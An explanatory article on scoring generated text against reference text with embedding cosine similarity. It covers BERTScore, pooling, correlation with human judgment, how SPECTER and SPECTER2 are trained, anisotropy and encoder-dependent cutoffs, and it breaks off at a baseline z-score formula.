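# Embedding cosine similarity as a score for matching generated text to reference text, and where it misleads

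## How is a generated text scored against a reference with embeddings?

People who evaluate language models use embedding cosine similarity to compare a generated text with a reference text, usually one that a person wrote. For example, they may compare a model's answer with a reference answer, or its peer review with a human referee's. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a vector, called its embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The score ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at a right angle.

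The method spread because human evaluation is expensive. In *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) still treat human judgment as the gold standard, but its use on a large scale is limited because it is costly and hard to reproduce. They describe cosine similarity as the most common way to compare two sentence embeddings.

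### Why counting shared words was not enough

Older metrics count shared words. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures the share of n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in the generated text that also occur in the reference. It combines the shares for several values of n and lowers the score if the generated text is shorter than the reference. ROUGE, which comes from summarisation, mainly measures how much of the reference recurs in the generated text. Its variant ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

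Both metrics give low scores to a correct paraphrase. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second has the right meaning. ROUGE-L ranks them in the same order. The wrong sentence shares "people like" with the reference, which is two of the sentence's five words and two of the reference's four, and the harmonic mean of 2/5 and 2/4 is 0.44. The right sentence shares only "cars", one of four words in each, and gets 0.25.

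An encoder can avoid the error because, after training on large collections of text, it places words and sentences with similar uses close together, so "imported" is near "foreign".

### From text to score in five steps

A widely used encoder, Hugging Face's *all-mpnet-base-v2*, shows the usual procedure.

1. Tokenise. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. By default this encoder keeps the first 384 and drops the rest.
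2. Encode. The network computes a vector of 768 numbers for each token. The vector depends on the surrounding text, so "bank" gets different vectors beside "river" and beside "loan".
3. Pool. The program reduces the token vectors to a single vector, here by averaging them.
4. Normalise. It divides that vector by its own length, so that the result has length 1.
5. Multiply. The dot product of the two normalised vectors is the cosine similarity.

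Pooling is the step where practice varies most. Some encoders use the first token's vector for the whole text, and others use the last token's vector or a weighted average with learned weights. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), whose *Sentence-BERT* made this kind of scoring practical, also tried the largest value in each position but chose the plain average as their default. In *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), the plain average did better than learned weights. However, averaging gives each word little direct weight in a long text. In a text of 300 tokens, the vector for one "not" makes up a three-hundredth of the mean, and the word has more influence only to the extent that it changes the vectors of the tokens around it.

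The cosine of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

Suppose a toy encoder represents each token as a vector of three numbers, and a generated text has two tokens with the vectors (6, 2, 1) and (2, 4, −1). Their average is (4, 3, 0), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the normalised vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). If the reference has the token vectors (1, 5, 2) and (5, 3, −2), their average is (3, 4, 0), which also has length 5 and normalises to (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product of the two normalised vectors is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees.

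Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the two vectors, so replacing (4, 3, 0) with (8, 6, 0) doesn't change the score. Swapping the two texts doesn't change it either. The score can range from −1 to 1, but unrelated texts seldom score near 0. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026), written explanations of unrelated drug-safety questions scored about 0.30 to 0.40 against each other.

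### One vector per text or one per token

BERTScore (Zhang et al.) keeps a vector for every token instead of pooling them, and computes the cosine between each token of the generated text and each token of the reference. To get precision, it takes each generated token's highest cosine with any reference token and averages these values. Recall is calculated the same way, but starting from each reference token and finding its highest cosine with any generated token. Evaluators usually report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

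Suppose the reference is "imported cars" and the generated text is "foreign cars sell", and the best matches for "foreign", "cars" and "sell" have cosines of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. Precision is (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 3, or 0.67. Recall is (0.8 + 0.9) / 2, or 0.85. The extra word "sell" lowers precision but doesn't affect recall.

With one vector per text, cosine similarity can't distinguish an omission from an addition, because both change the vector's direction and lower the score. Separate precision and recall scores do distinguish them, which can be useful in practice. In *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols*, ChatCT, a system that drafts entries for the public trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov, reached a mean F1 of 0.82 against human entries. Recall was slightly higher than precision, which suggests that the drafts cover most of the registered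 text and sometimes add details.

The price is computation. Two texts of 500 tokens require 250,000 token comparisons under BERTScore and one dot product under the single-vector method.

### Three uses of the same number

#### A graded score against one reference

Most published evaluations report the cosine itself, averaged over many pairs of texts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Re²*, assembled 70,668 human reviews of conference submissions and trained language models on them to write reviews. They then compared the models' reviews of 1,000 other papers with the human ones using EmbedCos, the cosine between all-mpnet-base-v2 embeddings. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 0.460 before this training and 0.730 after it, which they take as a sign of high semantic alignment with real reviews.

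The other metrics on the same reviews give less reason for confidence. ROUGE-L rose only from 16.3 to 17.9 on a scale of 100, and BERTScore recall fell from 58.6 to 53.1. Length may also affect the score. Most reviews in the dataset run from 300 to 1,100 tokens, so the encoder, at its default setting, cuts off the later part of many of them.

Maleki and Ghahari (2024), in *Clinical Trials Protocol Authoring using LLMs*, had GPT models write sections of diabetes trial protocols and compared each with the real section by cosine similarity. GPT-4 scored 0.63 with no example protocols in the prompt and 0.81 with two. Maleki and Ghahari don't name the encoder. In explaining the metric, they mention both word embeddings and TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives rare words more weight. Cosine similarity between TF-IDF vectors is another measure of shared words, so a cosine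 score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also names the encoder.

Zeinali, O'Neil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans*, used Sentence-BERT embeddings to compare machine drafts with 26 sample plans that the US National Institutes of Health provides to grant applicants. The average cosine similarity was 0.64 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for Llama 3.3. The researchers also asked 21 experts, many of them research librarians, to rate plans drawn from ten of the samples. Nineteen were satisfied or very satisfied with the GPT draft they read, and four with the Llama draft. Cosine similarity ranked the two models in the same order as the experts did, but the 0.03 gap did not show how strongly the experts preferred GPT-4.1.

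#### A pass or fail decision at a cutoff

To use similarity as a pass/fail test, developers pick a threshold and count every answer that scores above it as correct. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building question-answering systems, includes such a test with a default cutoff of 0.8. Its documentation page, *Embedding Similarity Evaluator*, gives an example about the colour of the sky. The answer "The sky is typically blue", compared with a paragraph about scattered sunlight, scores 0.875 and passes. A reply that declines to answer for lack of context scores 0.722 and fails, only 0.15 below the correct answer.

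In another example on the same page, with a different encoder and a cutoff of 0.6, "The sky is yellow" scores 0.918 against the reference "The sky is blue". This wrong answer passes, and it would also have passed at a cutoff of 0.8. LlamaIndex warns that a high score does not guarantee a correct answer.

Other tools offer the same kind of test. The example in *Similarity (embeddings)*, a manual page for the prompt-testing tool Promptfoo, also sets the threshold at 0.8, and a developer forum thread, *OpenAI eval API*, shows a cosine grader with a pass threshold in OpenAI's evaluation interface. Developers do not agree on the cutoff. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, checked nine cosine cutoffs in the code of AI software and found values from 0.30 to 0.95.

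#### A search for the nearest text in a large pool

Using a single vector for each text has its clearest advantage when nobody knows in advance which reference a generated text should match, and the evaluator has to find the closest one among thousands. Reimers and Gurevych worked out how long it takes to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. A network that takes both sentences of a pair as input has to run once for each of the 49,995,000 pairs, which took about 65 hours on one GPU. Sentence-BERT encodes each sentence once, which takes about 5 seconds in total, and computing the cosines takes another hundredth of a second.

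*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) applies such a search to research ideas written by a language model. It uses SPECTER2, an encoder built for scientific papers, to search 27,589 papers published after the cutoff date for the literature the idea generator could use. For each idea, it retrieves the 20 nearest papers and keeps those with a cosine of at least 0.96. The idea's grade is based on the citations and publication venue of the best remaining paper, or is zero if none remain. The cosine is used only to decide whether an idea has a match, but an error in that decision affects the grade.

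### Measuring whether the score agrees with people

Whether these uses are sound depends on how well the score agrees with human judgment. Researchers measure that agreement with a few statistics, and four invented answers can illustrate them. Suppose a reader rates each answer from 0 to 10, and an encoder embeds each answer and the reference, giving a cosine similarity for each pair.

| Answer | Reader's rating | Cosine |
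|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.91 |
| B | 7 | 0.84 |
| C | 4 | 0.87 |
| D | 2 | 0.70 |

Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The reader's order is A, B, C, D and the order by cosine is A, C, B, D. Only B and C are swapped, so the Spearman correlation is 0.8.

Kendall's tau compares how two rankings order each pair of answers. Four answers form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five of them and disagree on one, B and C. Tau is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. It has the same range as Spearman correlation but is usually lower on the same data, so a tau of 0.5 and a Spearman correlation of 0.5 do not indicate equal agreement.

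AUROC applies when the human judgment is yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true match gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Suppose the reader accepts A and B and rejects C and D. The accepted answer has the higher cosine in three of the four possible pairs of an accepted and a rejected answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank false matches above true ones.

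How well cosine similarity agrees with human judgment depends a great deal on the encoder. Reimers and Gurevych computed the Spearman correlation between cosine similarity and human similarity ratings on seven collections of sentence pairs. For BERT, the general language model they started from, the average correlation was 0.29 when the first token's vector represented the sentence and 0.55 when the mean of all token vectors did. After they trained the model on labelled sentence pairs, the average rose to 0.75.

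Some researchers report the Pearson correlation instead, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. In *SEFORA* (2026), a study of feedback on student essays, the correlation with human similarity scores was below 0.1 for BLEU and below 0.3 for cosines from two common small encoders. Cosines from a large commercial encoder from OpenAI reached 0.67, but only when the researchers put a short description of the task before each text.

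Group averages are weaker evidence. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical question answering, answers that a language model judged correct had a mean cosine of 0.695 with the reference answer, against 0.284 for those it judged incorrect. The averages are far apart, but they don't show how often incorrect answers outscored correct ones, which is what AUROC measures.

Spearman correlation, Kendall's tau and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores, so a good value on any of them does not justify a particular cutoff. If another encoder gave each of the four answers a cosine 0.1 lower, all three statistics would stay the same. But at a cutoff of 0.8, A, B and C would pass with the first encoder and only A would pass with the second.

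## What does an encoder such as SPECTER learn to treat as similar?

An encoder's training determines which texts get similar embeddings, and so which pairs get a high cosine. Developers usually start with a general language model such as BERT and train it further on pairs of texts they count as related, for example two sentences with the same meaning, two sentences from the same part of an encyclopedia article, or two papers, one of which cites the other. A high cosine therefore means different things for encoders trained on different kinds of pairs.

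### Sentence-BERT: pairs of sentences

Reimers and Gurevych trained the main version of Sentence-BERT on about a million sentence pairs, each labeled entailment (the first sentence implies the second), contradiction (they conflict) or neutral (neither). The same network encodes the two sentences as embeddings u and v. A small classifier then predicts the label from u, v and the absolute difference between them in each position. Training adjusts the network and the classifier together to improve these predictions.

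This training favours embeddings from which the classifier can distinguish a contradiction from an entailment. It doesn't require contradictory sentences to have a low cosine, because the loss (the quantity that training reduces) contains neither a distance nor a cosine. It therefore differs from contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of paired texts together and pushes those of unpaired texts apart.

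Reimers and Gurevych also trained a version on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, teaching the network to make the cosine of u and v match the rating. They trained a third version contrastively on triplets of Wikipedia sentences, two from the same section of an article and one from a different section of that article. In a triplet about Alice Arnold, training pulls together a sentence about joining the BBC's radio drama company in 1988 and one about media attention in 2012, although they report unrelated events, and pushes away a sentence about playing golf. After training on 1.8 million triplets, the encoder put the same-section sentence closer than the other one in 80% of new cases.

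Reimers and Gurevych tested their encoders on seven collections of human similarity ratings. One of these, the STS (semantic textual similarity) benchmark, has 8,628 sentence pairs from captions, news and forums. Cosines from the version trained only on inference labels had a Spearman correlation of 0.77 with the benchmark's ratings, which rose to 0.85 after further training on the benchmark's own training pairs.

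A good result on the STS benchmark is weak evidence that an encoder captures other kinds of similarity. Reimers and Gurevych also tested encoders on 6,000 pairs of arguments from social media about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where a high rating required both a similar claim and similar reasoning. InferSent, an older encoder that also learned from inference labels, had a correlation of 0.68 on the benchmark but only 0.27 on the arguments. TF-IDF word counts had a correlation of 0.43 on the arguments.

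Training Sentence-BERT on the argument ratings raised the correlation to 0.74 when the training data covered all three topics, but it fell to 0.51 when the researchers trained on two topics and tested on the third. A BERT model that reads both arguments together got 0.57 in the same test. Reimers and Gurevych suggest that two topics are too few for an encoder to learn to place arguments from a new topic close together when their claims and reasons are similar.

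### SPECTER: papers linked by citation

Few collections of scientific papers come with human similarity ratings, but nearly every paper has a reference list. To train *SPECTER*, Cohan, Feldman and colleagues (2020) used citations as a sign that two papers are related. They started from SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific text, and trained it further on a large sample of citations.

SPECTER takes a paper's title followed by its abstract, with a separator between them. The final vector of a special token at the start of the input is the embedding of the whole paper, with no averaging over tokens. Once trained, the encoder needs no citation data, so it can embed a paper nobody has cited yet. Without the abstract, its average score on seven test tasks for paper embeddings dropped from 80.0 to 68.1 out of 100.

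Each training example is a triplet: a query paper Q, a paper P⁺ that Q cites, and a paper P⁻ that Q does not cite. The loss for one triplet is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\{\, d(Q, P^+) - d(Q, P^-) + m,\; 0 \,\}$$

where d is the Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two vectors, and m is a margin that Cohan and colleagues set to 1. Suppose the cited paper lies at distance 3 from the query and the uncited paper at distance 3.4. The loss is 3 − 3.4 + 1 = 0.6, so training moves the vectors to reduce it. If the uncited paper moves out to distance 4, the loss is 0 and the triplet has no further effect.

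The loss therefore constrains only the difference between the two distances. A cited paper at distance 3 and an uncited one at 4 satisfy it just as well as distances of 10 and 11. The loss doesn't fix how far apart two unrelated papers should be, and in practice unrelated papers can score very high. Jiang found that SPECTER2's base model gives pairs of AI papers cosines between 0.91 and 0.98. The loss also doesn't depend on why one paper cites another. If Q cites a paper to refute it, training pulls the two together just as it would if Q built on that paper's result.

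Cohan and colleagues chose the uncited papers in two ways. For each of about 146,000 query papers, they built up to five triplets, 684,000 in all. In three of the five, the uncited paper was random. A random paper is usually about a different subject, so an encoder can learn to separate it by vocabulary alone. In the other two, the uncited paper was a "hard negative", a paper cited by one of the query paper's references but not by the query paper itself. For example, a paper on machine translation might cite one on attention, which cites one on speech recognition. If the translation paper doesn't cite the speech paper, the speech paper can serve as a hard negative. Training without hard negatives lowered the average score only slightly, from 80.0 to 78.4.

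SPECTER learned from citations and did well at predicting them. In one test, it had to rank up to five papers that a query paper cites above 25 random ones. It scored 88.3 on a measure that reaches 100 when all the cited papers rank above the random ones, compared with 63.5 for Sentence-BERT and 48.3 for SciBERT. Other tasks included predicting a paper's subject category and finding papers that people had opened in the same browsing session. All the tasks test some form of relatedness, but none tests whether two papers report the same finding.

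### Euclidean distance in training, cosine in use

Most people who use SPECTER compare its vectors by cosine, but its training loss uses Euclidean distance, and the two measures can rank candidates differently. Suppose a query has the vector (4, 3) and there are two candidates, A at (8, 6) and B at (4, 2). A points in the same direction as the query, so its cosine is 1, but its distance is 5. B has a cosine of 0.98 and a distance of 1. A is therefore the closer match by cosine, although B is much closer by Euclidean distance.

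Euclidean distance and cosine give the same ranking if every vector has length 1, because the squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2 cos(u, v). But a user who normalises SPECTER's vectors after training discards differences in length that could have affected the loss. Cohan and colleagues tried a normalised cosine in the loss, and it worked less well than Euclidean distance. In their citation tests, they compared the raw vectors by distance.

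It is uncertain how much accuracy drops when the training and scoring measures differ. In a test of paper recommendations, Cohan and colleagues normalised the vectors and used the cosine as one of ten inputs to a ranking model. SPECTER still beat every other method, but only by 53.9 to 53.4 over the next best. In *SemCSE*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) trained another encoder for scientific text once with a Euclidean loss and once with a cosine loss, and the two versions averaged 65.76 and 65.72 on a benchmark of 24 tasks. This suggests that the choice of training measure matters little, but it doesn't show what happens when an encoder learns with one measure and users compare its vectors with the other. Anyone with a set of known matches can test this by ranking the same candidates with both measures.

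### What SPECTER2 added

In *SPECTER2*, Singh (2023) describes the successor to SPECTER that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released to fix two weaknesses. Almost 70% of SPECTER's training data came from computer science and biomedicine, and BM25, a word-matching formula, did better than SPECTER on a citation test covering other fields. SPECTER also learned only from citations, which might not be the best preparation for other tasks, such as predicting a paper's subject.

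Ai2 trained SPECTER2 in two stages. The first, which produces the base model, repeats SPECTER's method on ten times as much data, about 6 million triplets from 23 fields, including art, law and geology. The positive paper may now cite the query or appear in its references. The loss still uses Euclidean distance.

The second stage adds eight large training tasks of four kinds: classification, regression (predicting a number, such as a paper's citation count), proximity (finding similar papers) and search from a short query. When Ai2 trained a single embedding on all of them together, the results were worse than the base model's, so it used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to each layer of the network. Training changes only the adapter's weights. Each kind of task has its own adapter, so a paper's embedding depends on which adapter the user loads.

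Ai2's model page, *specter2*, recommends loading the base model with the adapter for the task, and using the proximity adapter for any task that fits none of the four kinds. Short queries have a separate adapter because the base model learned from titles and abstracts. Many users load the base model alone, and the names make this easy to do by accident. Until August 2023, the base model was named "allenai/specter2". Ai2 then renamed it "specter2_base" and gave the old name to the proximity adapter, so an evaluation that reports only "SPECTER2" may have used either.

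Leaving out the adapter has a smaller effect than this advice might suggest. On SciRepEval, Ai2's 24-task benchmark, the base model averages 69.1 and the adapters 71.1. On a citation recommendation test, the figures are 38.0 and 38.4. For some purposes the base model is better. Brinner and Zarrieß had each encoder match titles to abstracts for 6,000 papers. The correct abstract ranked 4.5 on average with the base model, 5.3 with the proximity adapter and 10.3 with the original SPECTER. Adapters change the embedding, but it is still based on citations.

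### A shared topic is not a shared claim

Papers cite each other because they share a topic, a method or a dataset, or because one disputes the other. Brinner and Zarrieß list further reasons why citation is a noisy sign of shared meaning. Authors cite famous papers that have little to do with their own, they cite out of courtesy, and citation habits differ between disciplines. A missing citation is also weak evidence that two papers are unrelated, since authors may not have known about a closely related paper. SPECTER's training could then use that paper as a negative example and push its embedding away.

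*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough measure of how much a paper has in common with the work it cites. In this benchmark, language models predict the title and abstract of a future paper, and an LLM judge rates from 1 to 10 how close the prediction comes to the real contribution. For comparison, the judge also rated a random paper from the same subject category, which got 1.3 on average, and a paraphrase of the real abstract, which got 10. A paper from the real paper's reference list got 4.3, even though the researchers used only references that were especially influential for it. A citation link thus indicates far more similarity than a shared field does, but much less than a shared contribution would, and SPECTER's loss counts such links as matches.

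The most direct test of what the embeddings capture comes from invasion biology, the study of species that spread into new ecosystems. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) argue in *SemCSE-Multi* that similarity is undefined until someone specifies which aspect to compare. For example, one researcher may want studies that test the same hypothesis in any species, while another may want all studies of a particular species, whatever hypothesis they test.

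Brinner and Zarrieß had 954 abstracts with human labels showing which of the field's ten most prominent hypotheses each one addresses. They counted two abstracts as similar if both addressed the same hypothesis. For the other aspects, a language model rated the similarity of every pair among 250 abstracts, one aspect at a time. Brinner and Zarrieß then computed the Spearman correlation between these judgments and the embedding similarities from SPECTER, SPECTER2 (with the proximity adapter) and their own encoder, which produces a separate embedding for each aspect.

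| Aspect | SPECTER | SPECTER2 | Embedding for that aspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis (human labels) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Hypothesis (model ratings) | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Research question | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Species | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Ecosystem | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Methodology | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Recommendation | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

SPECTER's similarity follows the species and the ecosystem somewhat more closely than the hypothesis. The difference is smaller for SPECTER2, with 0.30 for species and 0.27 for hypothesis. Neither encoder follows any one aspect closely. A high score from either could come from a shared organism, habitat or question, or a little of each, and the source can't be identified from the score alone.

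The correlations are low partly because the human labels only distinguish the same hypothesis from a different one, which limits how high a Spearman correlation can go. If one abstract in ten shared the query's hypothesis, a score that ranked every match above every non-match would reach only about 0.52. On that assumption, SPECTER2's 0.22 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.71, and the 0.42 of the embedding made for hypotheses to roughly 0.90. The model ratings are noisy too, since the human labels correlate at only 0.35 with the model's ratings for hypothesis. Even so, the embedding made for hypotheses did much better against the same judgments, so the abstracts contain information about the hypothesis that SPECTER's geometry represents only weakly.

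Two papers can also address the same hypothesis without making the same claim. The biotic resistance hypothesis holds that ecosystems with more species are harder to invade. A study that confirms it and a study that contradicts it would count as a match in this test because both address it.

Other uses call for a kind of similarity that has little to do with topic. In *ResearchStudio-Idea*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted to group machine-learning papers by research strategy, even when one was about images and another about text. They had a language model describe the strategy of each of 1,891 papers, then rewrite the description without subject-specific terms. They embedded the rewritten descriptions with SPECTER2 and with a general-purpose OpenAI encoder, and ran the same clustering procedure on both sets of embeddings.

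The OpenAI embeddings formed 31 clusters and the SPECTER2 embeddings formed 23. The OpenAI clusters also had a higher silhouette score, 0.584 against 0.438 for SPECTER2. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when items lie much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. With a larger minimum cluster size, the gap widened to 0.561 against 0.333. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to SPECTER2's citation training, which ties the arrangement of its embeddings to topic.

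That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because SPECTER2 was trained on titles and abstracts, and rewritten strategy descriptions are a different kind of text. Silhouette also measures how compact the clusters are, not whether their members share a strategy, as another of Zhao and colleagues' tests shows. When they gave the OpenAI encoder the original descriptions, with the subject terms left in, the silhouette at some settings rose to 0.884, far above any other result. But the papers had fallen into two huge clusters, one about engineering choices in deep learning and the other about formal and analytic work. So a general-purpose encoder, without citation training, also sorts by topic when the text is full of subject vocabulary, and it can group two papers on diffusion models together even if they use diffusion in different ways.

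## What does a score of 0.9 mean?

A cosine of 0.9 doesn't show on its own whether two texts match. With some encoders, only texts with nearly the same content score that high, but with others, randomly chosen texts do too.

In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) embedded comments from two political Reddit forums with three encoders and computed the average cosine between random pairs. The average was 0.924 for DeBERTa-v3, a general language model that was not trained to compare sentences. It was 0.520 for BGE and 0.111 for all-mpnet-base-v2, which were both trained to do so. The corresponding angles are about 22, 59 and 84 degrees. At a cutoff of 0.8, the default in LlamaIndex, a typical pair of unrelated comments would pass with DeBERTa and fail with the other two.

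### Why unrelated texts can score high

Suppose an encoder puts a 3 in the first position of every vector, and only the other two positions depend on the text. Text A gets (3, 1, 0) and text B gets (3, 0, 1). Their dot product is 9 and each has length √10, so their cosine is 0.9. Subtracting the shared part (3, 0, 0) leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0. Text C, at (3, −1, 0), is the opposite of A in the part that varies, but A and C still have a cosine of 0.8.

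For vectors built like this, the cosine is

$$\cos(u, v) = a + (1 - a)\, r$$

where a is the shared part's fraction of the squared length (here 9/10) and r is the cosine of what remains. With a at 0.9, the whole range of r from −1 to 1 fits between 0.8 and 1. A rise in r from 0 to 0.5 moves the score only from 0.90 to 0.95, but with a at 0.1 it would move the score from 0.10 to 0.55. Real embeddings follow the formula only roughly, because the shared part isn't equally large in every text.

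Researchers call this crowding of embeddings into a narrow range of directions anisotropy. In an isotropic space, where no direction is more common than another, random pairs would have an average cosine of 0. For a large collection of vectors of length 1, the average cosine between pairs almost equals the squared length of their mean vector. Vectors spread evenly over all directions cancel out, so their mean is near zero. The mean vector of the Reddit comments had a length of about 0.96 under DeBERTa and 0.33 under all-mpnet-base-v2.

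*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 by averaging the cosines between the vectors of random words in context. In almost every layer of all three models, the vectors lay in a narrow cone. GPT-2's average cosine was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. Upper layers were generally more anisotropic, but BERT's second-to-last layer was more anisotropic than its last.

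The shared part can be concentrated in a few positions of the vector. Liu and Shu cite a 2021 finding by Timkey and van Schijndel that a few "rogue dimensions" can dominate the cosine. For example, suppose one position out of 768 holds the value 10 in every text's vector, and the other 767 vary around zero with a typical size of 0.3. The squared values add up to 100 for that one position and about 69 for the others combined. That position alone would give two unrelated texts a cosine of about 100/169, or 0.59.

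### What newer encoders changed

Developers of newer sentence encoders reduce anisotropy through contrastive training on vectors of length 1. You (2025), in *Semantics at an Angle*, describes the usual loss, InfoNCE:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(u, v)/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(u, v_i)/\tau)}$$

Here u is a text's embedding, v is the embedding of its true match, and the v_i are the embeddings of N candidates, including the match. The temperature τ is a small constant that controls how much a given difference in cosine affects the loss. The loss falls when u's cosine with v rises or its cosines with the other candidates fall. Lowering the cosines of non-matches spreads the embeddings over the sphere.

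In the Reddit data, embeddings from the two sentence encoders were spread more evenly across directions than DeBERTa's. The direction along which the embeddings varied most accounted for 3–4% of their variance under the sentence encoders, compared with 32% under DeBERTa.

InfoNCE, like SPECTER's triplet loss, depends only on the differences between cosines, not on their absolute level. A match at 0.9 and a non-match at 0.8 give the same loss as a match at 0.3 and a non-match at 0.2. With a single non-match and a temperature of 0.05, that loss is 0.127. At a temperature of 0.01 it is only 0.00005, so further training would hardly push the non-match away. This may be why a sentence encoder such as BGE can give unrelated comments an average cosine of 0.52.

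### The range depends on the encoder and the texts

Choi (2026), in *Beyond coauthorship*, embedded 120,323 papers from 34 transport journals with SPECTER2 and found a median cosine of 0.833 between two arbitrary papers. *An Artificial Intelligence Driven Semantic Similarity-Based Pipeline for Rapid Literature* (2025) reports the range of scores from two encoders for a tool that scores candidate papers by their similarity to an input paper. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, had language models write hypotheses based on published papers and compared the hypotheses using an OpenAI encoder. The table lists these figures with Jiang's range for AI papers and the Reddit averages.

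| Encoder | Texts compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Random Reddit comments | 0.924 (mean) |
| BGE | Random Reddit comments | 0.520 (mean) |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Random Reddit comments | 0.111 (mean) |
| SPECTER2 | Random transport papers | 0.833 (median) |
| SPECTER2 base | AI and machine-learning papers | 0.91 to 0.98 (range) |
| SPECTER2 | Candidates in a literature search | 0.756 to 0.945 (range) |
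| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Candidates in a literature search | 0.070 to 0.804 (range) |
| text-embedding-3-small | Hypotheses about different materials papers | 0.39 (mean) |
| text-embedding-3-small | Hypotheses about different biology papers | 0.30 (mean) |

A SPECTER2 score of 0.90 is well above the median for two transport papers but below the entire range Jiang reports for AI papers. Some of this difference may come from the version of SPECTER2, but the collection also matters because papers from a single field share vocabulary and citations, which brings their embeddings closer together.

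The literature-search tool kept papers scoring above 0.924 with SPECTER2, which left 11, and above 0.659 with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which left 20. If the cutoffs were swapped, all the candidates would pass with SPECTER2, because every score was above 0.659, and none would pass with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, because no score reached 0.924. The SPECTER2 cutoff was only 0.021 below the highest SPECTER2 score. The tool's developers warn that such a narrow range requires an extremely precise threshold, which may not suit every input paper and can let in false positives. Jiang's cutoff of 0.96 for matching research ideas to papers has the same problem.

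Some systems rescale the scores to hide the narrow range. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) describes how the organisers of AAAI, a large AI conference, looked for papers that authors had also submitted elsewhere. OpenReview, the platform that handles the submissions, scored pairs of papers with SPECTER2 and SciNCL, another encoder for scientific papers. It rescaled each encoder's scores to between 0 and 1 within a batch, then averaged the two.

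The rescaled number depends on the rest of the batch. If the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest 1, a cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.57 in a batch that runs from 0.91 to 0.98 but 0.92 in a batch that runs from 0.83 to 0.96. This dependence did little harm at AAAI, because OpenReview used the scores only to keep the 400 closest matches for each paper and then dropped the pairs with no author in common. But an evaluator who reported 0.92 as a measure of similarity would mislead readers.

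A rank is often easier to interpret than a score. *Science or Slop?* (2026) pairs each of 143 fully AI-written papers with a human paper of the same type, usually one that the AI paper cites. The average SPECTER2 cosine within a pair was 0.927, which is hard to interpret on its own. Ranking all 143 human papers by their similarity to each AI paper put the assigned partner first in 37 cases and in the top ten in 101, with a median rank of 4. Random ordering would put the partner first about once and in the top ten about ten times. The ranks show that SPECTER2 detects a real relation between the paired papers, although it usually places some other paper closer.

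### Comparing a score with a baseline

To interpret a single score, an evaluator can measure the baseline distribution, the set of scores that the same method gives to pairs known not to match. In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) did this for a bioengineering benchmark. They gave language models the text of 218 research papers without the abstracts, asked them to write the abstracts, and compared the results with the originals.

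Their score starts from an F1 like BERTScore's, but it matches sentences instead of tokens. A program splits both abstracts into sentences, embeds each with all-mpnet-base-v2 and matches it to the closest sentence in the other abstract.

A second model then estimates how likely the sentences in each matched pair are to contradict each other, and the final score is

$$\text{score} = F_1 \times (1 - \text{contradiction})$$

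where contradiction is the average of these probabilities. If F1 is 0.80 and the average probability is 0.10, the score is 0.72. If the probability rises to 0.50, the score falls to 0.40.

Ye and colleagues also scored 23,870 pairs of real abstracts from different papers, grouped by how closely related the papers were. The average score was 0.222 for papers in different subfields, 0.301 for papers in the same subfield, and 0.430 for papers that experts had nominated as addressing the same research question. One article that contributors had submitted twice scored 0.997 against itself.

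One of the 218 papers concerns "mechanical memory" in stem cells, which keep traces of the stiffness of the surface they grew on. An abstract written by LongCat-Flash-Thinking, a large reasoning model, scored 0.69, while one by Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, scored 0.38. The Gemma abstract was about the right paper but scored below the average for two different papers on the same question.

The distance from the baseline, in standard deviations, is

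$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline mean}}{\text{baseline standard deviation}}$$

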